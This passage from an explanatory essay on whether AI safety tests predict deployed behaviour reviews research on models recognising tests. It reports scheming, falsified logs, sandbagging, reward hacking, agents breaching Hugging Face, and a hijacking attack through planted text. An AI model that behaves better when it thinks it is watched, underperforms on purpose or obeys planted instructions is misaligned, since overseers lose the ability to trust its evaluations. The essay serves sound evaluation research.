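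The models rarely mentioned being tested. When they answered 1,000 MASK questions three times each, at least 93.9% of every model's answers contained no sign that it recognised a test. The internal score barely predicted which questions would lead a model to mention being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and a random direction predicted better for four of the six models. Adding the test-like direction to the network's activity did make the models mention tests more often, so the direction is connected to what they say. However, benchmark questions differ from chat messages in subject and format, and the direction may partly reflect those differences. The study also did not measure whether recognising a test made the models more honest.

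Anthropic has used a method for reading its models' internal activity to look for signs that they recognise a test. It found such signs on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test for destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that Anthropic didn't also measure how the models behaved under matched ordinary conditions. The figures show that the models distinguish tests from real use, but not whether they act on the difference.

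OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) compares a model's awareness of being tested with its conduct. *Metagaming* is reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored when the task doesn't mention it. The researchers followed OpenAI's o3 through a period of training for ability, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one scenario, the model has to give a safety board a copy of answers it submitted privately, and can falsify the copy to look less power-seeking. Over the training period, o3 reasoned more and more about who might be checking, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it started.

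A model that stops mentioning tests is equally hard to interpret. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between that stage and release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learnt to behave well for good reasons or to leave its reasoning about tests unwritten.

Telling a model that it is deployed may not stop it from acting as if it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model built to produce a certain marker more often when the system prompt announces an evaluation. A line saying that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but a line saying that it was a deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under test.

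### Suppressing recognition

Researchers can find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by keeping the task the same and changing only the recognition. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation company, did this in their work on *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. According to a summary by Vishwarupe and colleagues, training against covert actions made them rarer in tests but also made the model more aware of its situation. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being tested, and rarer when they introduced such reasoning.

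So at least part of the improvement depended on recognising the test. But the experiment doesn't measure the rate in deployment, because even when the model doesn't reason about being tested, a scheming test differs from ordinary use in many other ways.

Anthropic suppresses a model's recognition of tests by finding a direction inside the network that separates tests from ordinary conversations, as Heidari and colleagues did, and removing it while the model works. The Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that suppressing one such direction moderately increased misconduct. The rate rose above that of the unaltered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing random directions had much smaller effects, so disturbing the network doesn't fully explain the increase.

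The increase was mainly in cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, according to another passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Real users may therefore see more of this misconduct than the tests suggest. But Anthropic also suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, the same suspicion would protect the model in real use, and removing it in tests would make the model look worse than it is.

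Such experiments are easy to misread without controls. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing test recognition did not increase self-preservation bias in either of two models. In one of them, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the measured rate fell from 33.2% to 22.4% with steering towards recognition and to 27.0% with steering away from it. Because opposite changes both lowered the rate, the most likely causes are noise and the disturbance from steering itself. The result is therefore only weak evidence that recognition doesn't matter.

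In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Signs that models recognise tests have kept increasing since then. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in the company's automated audits, Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI also reports more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, in a system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

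A score of 6 on Anthropic's scale means that the internal readings connect the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. The 43% is therefore more worrying than a count of remarks about tests would be. But the figure is based on a judge's interpretation of each transcript, not on a comparison with the same model under other conditions. Cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, including whether it made the model look better or worse.

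An outsider can get some idea with a much cruder experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a *honeypot*, a task with a tempting way to cheat, and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work tentative, and this experiment covers a single environment. But Fable 5.2's good record on most of the honeypots, where it almost never cheated, didn't carry over even to another benchmark, an ordinary programming task with a known flaw, on which it did cheat.

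### How far the sceptical argument goes

These findings support a sceptical argument about sandboxes. According to this argument, advanced models recognise most tests and change their behaviour when they do, which makes them look better than they are by an amount nobody can measure. Good conduct in a sandbox would then be weak evidence of how a model behaves once deployed.

Models recognise some tests and not others, and the methods for detecting recognition may miss cases. Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Testers can make recognition harder by replaying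 real conversations, which brings recognition rates close to those in production, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. But OpenAI warns that inconsistent answers from simulated tools can still reveal the test. It also warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so testers need to recheck its realism with each model.

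The suppression experiments support the claim that models behave differently when they recognise a test, at least for covert actions and some kinds of misuse. However, the effects Anthropic reports are modest and concern particular models and behaviours, so a developer can't assume that the effect will be as small in the next model.

The claim that recognising a test always makes models look better has the least support. OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from anonymised records of Codex, its coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures from the study, by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were under test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases,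 depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The models' guesses about a test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected the warning 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the material, it respected the warning only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers didn't assign these guesses at random, so the wrong ones may have come from cases that were harder anyway. They also say that the matching between tests and real cases was approximate. Still, the gap between tests and real cases was in the same direction for all six models, which is good evidence against assuming that tests always make models look better than they are.

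The comparison also shows that developers can sometimes measure the effect. Models that did better on OpenAI's test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them even though its rates were wrong. But developers can make this check only if they have records of real use, and only for behaviour common enough to appear in them. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest for rare and serious misconduct that a model would have reason to hide, in tests that are easy to recognise.

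Developers cannot assume that misconduct seen in tests happens only in tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in 2026 OpenAI disclosed misconduct by its agents both in its own internal work and on live systems outside the company. In the best-known incident, agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation breached the AI platform Hugging Face. This is strong evidence that a sandbox may fail to contain what happens inside it, but weaker evidence about how agents treat ordinary customers.

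### Why clean and bad results differ in weight

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in deployment-like conditions. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that the rate in deployment is below 10%. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 5 + 20 = 25%, and the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it.

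An average over many tests can't show how much a model's behaviour differs between test-like and deployment-like conditions. If half the trials are of each kind, a model that always misbehaves in test-like conditions and never in deployment-like ones has a 50% misbehaviour rate, and so does a model that misbehaves half the time in both. The evaluator therefore has to report the results for each condition separately.

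When a test finds no misconduct, its value depends on how many of the trials the model failed to recognise. Suppose a model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, behaves as it would in use when it doesn't, and never mistakes real use for a test. Only the unrecognised trials then carry information. After 10,000 clean trials, the rule of three gives these 95% limits:

| Share of trials recognised | Informative trials | Upper limit on the rate in use |
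|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 16% | 8,400 | 0.04% |
| 43% | 5,700 | 0.05% |
| 84% | 1,600 | 0.19% |
| 99% | 100 | 3% |
| 100% | 0 | none |

The middle three shares roughly match Anthropic's destructive-coding test, its audits of Mythos 5.2 and the highest figure in OpenAI's study of warnings. These figures come from different methods, so they only indicate the scale. On these assumptions, a model could recognise nearly half its tests without weakening the evidence much. The effect is probably worse in practice, because the scenarios that look most artificial often offer the strongest temptation to misbehave. If the model recognises all of those, the remaining trials may be too mild to provoke misconduct in any model.

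A bad result doesn't have this weakness, because one reproduced example is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. But the conditions that led to it may not occur in use. If the simulated restaurant sent back nonsense and the assistant invented an order number, the testers should first find out whether real restaurants' systems ever send such replies.

Grading itself can also change how a model behaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the regular Opus on ungraded ones. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and putting a visible grader in its environment. A tester who saw the model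 only under grading would overestimate the danger to someone using it for casual conversation, but the test result could be much closer to the danger for a company whose coding agent has to pass automatic checks all day.

A high score on a test of dangerous abilities is good evidence of the ability once the evaluator has ruled out shortcuts of the kind CAISI found. A low score is reassuring, but it has the same weakness as a record of good conduct, because the model may have *sandbagged*, or deliberately underperformed. In one scenario from OpenAI's study of metagaming, o3 learns that a high score will block its deployment. The released model misbehaved in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% before safety training. An evaluator who sees only the answers can't easily tell a deliberate wrong answer from an honest mistake, which is one reason some evaluators ask to look inside the model.

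## Measuring transfer by forecasting behaviour before release

Each method so far checks one premise of the transfer argument, such as whether the weights match or whether the model has recognised a test. A developer can also check the conclusion, by forecasting before release how often the new model will misbehave in use and comparing the forecast with the rate counted after release. If the two rates differ widely, at least one premise failed. They can still match when some premises are false, because errors can cancel.

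### Predicting one set of tests from another

In 2024, Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposed a version of this for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. In a *prediction evaluation*, someone sees the results of some initial tests, predicts the results of different ones, and gets a grade for accuracy. Chan's example is an imagined licensing regime in which a developer needs a regulator's approval:

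1. The developer submits a model with its test results, and the regulator builds new tests of the same kind of task with more varied inputs.
2. The regulator puts the developer in a monitored environment where it can't run the new tests on the model.
3. The regulator describes the new tests in detail.
4. For each test, it asks whether the model will succeed.
5. The developer answers yes or no.
6. The regulator compares the answers with what the model does.

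A developer that does no better than chance probably doesn't understand how its own results generalise. The regulator could then demand more tests or closer monitoring, or block the release. But a developer can beat 50% without that understanding. If the lunch assistant succeeds at 95% of the new tests, a developer who predicts "yes" every time scores 95%. Chan's suggested standard avoids this problem by comparing the developer's forecasts with those of independent experts who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

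Chan also points out that underestimating a danger may do more harm than overestimating it, because the developer may then release a harmful model. But if the regulator punishes underestimates more heavily, developers have a reason to exaggerate every danger. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind each prediction too, or penalising developers who repeatedly overestimate.

Chan raises the objection that a developer could skip the predictions and run the wider tests instead. That is fair for tests, but nobody can run a deployment in advance, so a forecast is the only option for real use.

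### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a way to make such forecasts from old conversations. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describes five steps. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.2, the researchers do the following:

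1. They pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which they call the *prefix*, and delete the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in an environment as close to the real product as they can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions for grading each one, and count. The share of replies that misbehave is the forecast.
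5. After release, they run the same graders on GPT-5.4's real conversations and compare.

The method simulates only one reply, so it would miss small differences that build up over a conversation, as they did among Ezaki and colleagues' agents. The researchers report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their Thinking versions. The data exclude people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, temporary chats, Enterprise accounts, the API, and conversations with attached files. The results therefore cover a large part of ChatGPT's use but not all of it, and people may well ask different things in a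 temporary chat.

The forecasts cover 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, help with violence and reinforcing a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or claiming to work in the background. One of these nine is *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the simulated and real replies.

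To measure how far apart a forecast r₁ and a real rate r₂ are, the researchers use

error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. This measure is a ratio, like k in the zero-failure bound, which makes it suitable for rare failures.

### What the researchers knew and when

A forecast is only a test if the forecaster can't adjust it to fit the outcome. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, which the paper places before the release. However, its measurement window implies a release on 5 March, so the registration and release may have been only hours apart. The researchers then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model had been in use for weeks. Nobody on the team looked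 at the real rates until the next day, so they made these forecasts without knowing the outcome, but too late for OpenAI to use them in deciding on the release.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one did. The other covers only nine of the categories and uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers converted scores on these prompts into rates of misbehaviour by fitting a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so this forecast may be less accurate than it could have been.

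After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their registered figures, both of which had flattered the simulation. They had miscalculated the forecasts from hard prompts, and they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. The table shows how the comparison changed:

| GPT-5.4 forecasts | Simulation beat the previous model's rate | Simulation beat hard prompts |
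|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Registered 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The simulation's pre-release forecasts did not significantly beat either hard prompts or the assumption that nothing would change. The corrected forecasts narrowly beat hard prompts, but the researchers say this result isn't confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Even after correction, the simulation did not significantly beat the assumption of no change.

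The p-values don't come from the ratio. They come from a score that measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. For K cases in N replies and a forecast p, it is

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. This score gives common behaviours more weight. Fabricated facts occurred 322.3 times per 100,000 replies, and the simulation underestimated them by a factor of 2.5. That hurt it more in the comparison with the previous model's rate than a much larger relative error on calculator hacking did. The overall verdict therefore depends heavily on a few common behaviours, and a developer who worries most about the rare ones should look at the categories individually.

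### Large changes and small ones

The simulation did best when a behaviour became much more or less common. In the harmful-content categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across three releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for hard prompts. Its one error was on GPT-5.2's sexual content, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Across all categories, including dishonesty, it predicted the direction correctly for 84% of large changes.

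Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the hard prompts about extremism, so these prompts could not predict a change in either direction. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got 8 directions right and the hard prompts got 9, so neither did much better than chance.

Lying about tools is a good example of what the simulation can add. GPT-5.2 did this 65.0 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 198.2 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 206.8. A developer who assumed no change would have underestimated the rate by a factor of about three.

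For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the deployed rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The first figure overstates the simulation's advantage, because using the previous model's rate amounts to forecasting no change, which must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in categories selected for changing that much. Before release, nobody knows which categories those will be.

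Forecast and real rates were also strongly correlated on a logarithmic scale (r = 0.91 over 60 pairs from three releases). But some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate well with the outcome. On the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both, but the largest is 21 for the simulation and 5 for the previous model's rates.

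The simulation's forecast was off by more than a factor of two in five of GPT-5.4's categories, and it was too low in all five. By Chan's argument, underestimates are the more harmful error. Five cases are too few to establish a bias, but they are a reason to allow a wider margin above a forecast than below it.

### The 21-fold miss

The largest error was on calculator hacking. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's real rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall of about 85%, when in fact the rate roughly tripled.

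Such an error can come from the inputs, because people sent GPT-5.4 different messages from those in the old conversations, or from the environment, because the simulation didn't run the model quite as ChatGPT does. To separate the two, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real conversations. If r(5.4→5.2) is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's prefixes, r(5.4→5.4) the rate when it answers its own, and r(5.4) the real rate, then

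r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

In the first bracket, only the prefixes differ, so it gives the input error. In the second, the model and the source of the prefixes are the same, so it gives the environment error. The two errors can partly cancel, as the errors did in the peanut example.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, according to the paper, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this. The finding is encouraging because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But the researchers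 had no later ChatGPT release on which to test the fix.

A developer can look for environment errors before release by replaying the current model's conversations with that same model and comparing the simulated rate with the known real rate. It could also correct for these errors by multiplying the current model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the current model's. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0. The corrected forecast for GPT-5.4 is therefore 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or 54.4, which is much closer to its real rate of 63.4 than the uncorrected forecast of 36.5. Over the nine harmful-content categories with published figures for both models, the correction lowers the typical error (the geometric mean) from about 1.5 to 1.4, compared with 1.6 for assuming no change. Because this calculation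 was done after the fact on so few categories, it only suggests that the correction is worth trying.

In the paper's data, the real rate of a misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was also revising system prompts during those weeks, so users may not be the only cause of the variation. The researchers conclude that they should probably have taken their prefixes from only the most recent conversations. A forecast also needs to state the period it covers. Theirs covered days 7 to 21 after release, and it could be wrong for the third month even if it was right for those two weeks.

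### Finding misbehaviour that nobody has listed

A forecast can cover only behaviours that someone has thought to count, so the method also includes an audit for new ones. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have caught it before release. They describe this as limited evidence because it is one success with a fairly common behaviour.

For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and the audit of real conversations found none. At exactly that rate, a behaviour would turn up about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of turning up fewer than 10 times. But the calculation assumes that the audit catches every behaviour that turns up at least 10 times, and one successful prediction is far too little evidence for that.

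### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

To check whether replaying real conversations makes a test harder to recognise, the researchers had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read whole transcripts and judge whether each was a test or ordinary use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment and for metagaming, the reasoning about oversight described earlier:

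| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Remarks on being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (school maths competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

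The judge correctly identified every group of standard tests at least 98.9% of the time, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question. The real conversations it misclassified as tests seem to have come mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The 26.80% figure comes mostly from one test, so it is a weaker guide to scheming tests in general than it seems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* breaks the results down by test. One of the 15 scheming tests supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts, and the model remarked on being tested in 43.68% of those. In the other 14 tests together, the share was about 2%, and in eight of them it was zero. But the judge recognised those tests almost every time too, so the lack of remarks doesn't mean that they looked real.

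The replayed conversations in this experiment were also the easiest kind to make convincing, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had taken part in itself. In a real forecast, a new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice that the style isn't its own. The experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

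An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read and change files or contact other services. The researchers can't let an unreleased model repeat these calls on live systems, because it might do the damage they want to forecast, so they had another language model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses. The test used about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with GPT-5.4 in Codex. The newer GPT-5.5 then redid the last part of each session.

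To make the responses more realistic, the researchers gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical answer, including any failures
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when that model had all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

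This is a large improvement, but it shows only that GPT-5.4 could no longer tell the difference. A more capable model might still be able to, and so might the agent itself while working. The original session also helps less when the new model takes different actions, and a change in behaviour is most likely in those sessions.

A more direct check was to replay GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself. OpenAI reports that the replayed rates of misaligned behaviour were just about within the error bars of the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. But the published results don't compare that prediction with GPT-5.5's real behaviour, so they don't show whether the method can forecast how a new model will behave as an agent.

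### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts of how often behaviours would occur in ChatGPT were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

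*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the experiment to five OpenAI models. The log-scale correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a common problem from a rare one, but they are far too imprecise to show that a product meets a limit of, say, 10 failures per 100,000 replies. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in ChatGPT, although the conversations are older than the behaviour.

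The public data are weakest on the work that agents do. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample have at most two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely connected with agents as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour, since those six categories make up most of that group. A few extreme values may be responsible. They do not explain the difference.

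An outsider would probably do worse than these results suggest. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the same safety layers as the real product. An outsider would have to use the API, and its results often differ from the chatbot's. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for misaligned behaviour in the three-model experiment rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In the five-model experiment, hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the errors for concealed uncertainty, which makes sense because a grader needs to know how sure the model was.

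Public conversations can also be used to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misconduct in artificial conversations, and for these the two rankings were almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.97). This may be because ordinary chats reveal something about serious misconduct, or because Petri's overall scores depend largely on common faults such as poor refusals and made-up facts, in which case both methods measure general quality. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed when o3 was the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out the bias.

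### The same graders and the same company

Deployment simulation uses the same graders before and after release, which makes the comparison fair but hides the graders' mistakes. A grader that misses half of all failures will miss about half both in the simulation and in real use, so the forecast can match the measured failure rate even when the true rate is twice as high. Several of OpenAI's graders rely on the model's written reasoning to detect dishonesty, and they would miss more of it if future models reasoned less openly.

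Even with better software, replaying old conversations can't forecast how a model will behave in new uses. Suppose the lunch assistant gains the ability to order for a whole office. None of the old conversations contain such a request, so replaying them can't show how often the assistant would order satay for an allergic colleague. Developers most need a forecast when a release brings a sudden change in what a model can do, but the researchers say that their results across the GPT-5 series are not evidence about such releases.

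All of these results also come from OpenAI, which built the models, chose the categories, owns the conversations and ran the graders. The researchers deserve credit for registering their forecasts and for publishing corrections that made their method look worse. But outsiders can't repeat the main experiment without the private conversations, and can run only a weaker version of it with WildChat. The researchers have asked other developers to measure how well public data predict the behaviour of those developers' models, which would at least show whether the WildChat results hold outside OpenAI. As a further safeguard, a regulator could hold the forecast and do the final measurement, as Chan's scheme suggests.

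### Forecasting what the sample doesn't contain

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI puts the limit for its own experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and says the method can't replace adversarial testing.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* describes a way to forecast behaviours too rare to appear in testing. Suppose a tester sends the lunch assistant 1,000 messages that try to get it to recommend satay to an allergic user, and it never does. Each message still has some probability of producing that answer, called its *elicitation probability*, which the tester can often calculate from the model's token probabilities. If the highest elicitation probabilities rise steadily as the sample grows, the tester can extend the trend to larger samples.

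The researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For large enough samples, theory suggests that the score exceeded by only one message in n should roughly follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose that one message in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). A sample ten times as large shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the line continues, the riskiest of 10,000 messages will succeed about 0.2% of the time (10⁻²·⁶⁷), and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time (10⁻¹·⁷⁸).

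The researchers tested this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been much larger. One reason is that a line through ten points depends heavily on which requests were in the sample.

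The same approach can forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment. That chance can be high even if each message is very unlikely to cause one. If 500,000 messages each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one of them will almost certainly do so.

Another approach makes the rare answer common and then corrects for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collects answers from that version, and gives each one a weight:

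weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose the original recommends satay once in 10,000 answers to a certain message, and the unsafe version does so in 20% of its answers. In 1,000 answers, the original would probably never do it, but the unsafe version would do it about 200 times. If each of those 200 answers has a weight of 0.0005, the estimate is 200 × 0.0005/1,000, which equals the original's rate of 1 in 10,000. The estimate will be too low if the original can fail in a way that the unsafe version almost never does.

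Both methods deal with rare answers, but neither shows which messages people will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* assumes that the test messages come from the same source as the real ones, and attackers who adapt to the model would break that assumption. A developer could apply either method to replayed conversations to study rare answers to realistic messages. Most outsiders could not, because they would need both the private conversations and the model's token probabilities. Creating an unsafe version by steering also requires access to the network itself.

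## When evaluators need direct access to the original system

Direct access can let evaluators study a company's product, through the live system or records of its use, or the underlying model, through its private reasoning, internal activity or weights. Neither kind of access replaces the other.

### Closer to the product, deeper into the model

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI got early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released product. Its team found two security flaws that could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. The product's other protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless, but the team got past them by adding a *hijacking* attack, in which planted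 text gives the agent new instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. An evaluator with only the model's weights might have learnt how readily the model obeys planted text, but would have missed the flaws in the software around it.

Lee and colleagues trained two networks to give nearly identical outputs, but one could quickly relearn Korean and the other couldn't. Only someone able to retrain the networks would have discovered this difference, because using them more would not have revealed it.

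Evaluators can also learn a lot from a company's documents and staff. When METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, it received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In a later review, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's risk report that argued its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. After seeing non-public material, METR found that the argument did not adequately support this claim, a gap that access to the models' weights would probably have done little to reveal.

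### The argument against black-box testing

Since at least 2024, researchers have argued that outside evaluators need more than black-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, restate much of the argument, which has four premises:

1. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of the inputs that a model could receive.
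2. Some dangerous behaviour appears only on inputs that the evaluator is unlikely to try.
3. A model can give safe answers for different reasons, and some of those reasons won't hold in use.
4. Evaluators who can work inside the model find some dangers that they would miss by sampling its answers.

If all four are true, a clean black-box result is weak evidence that a danger is absent.

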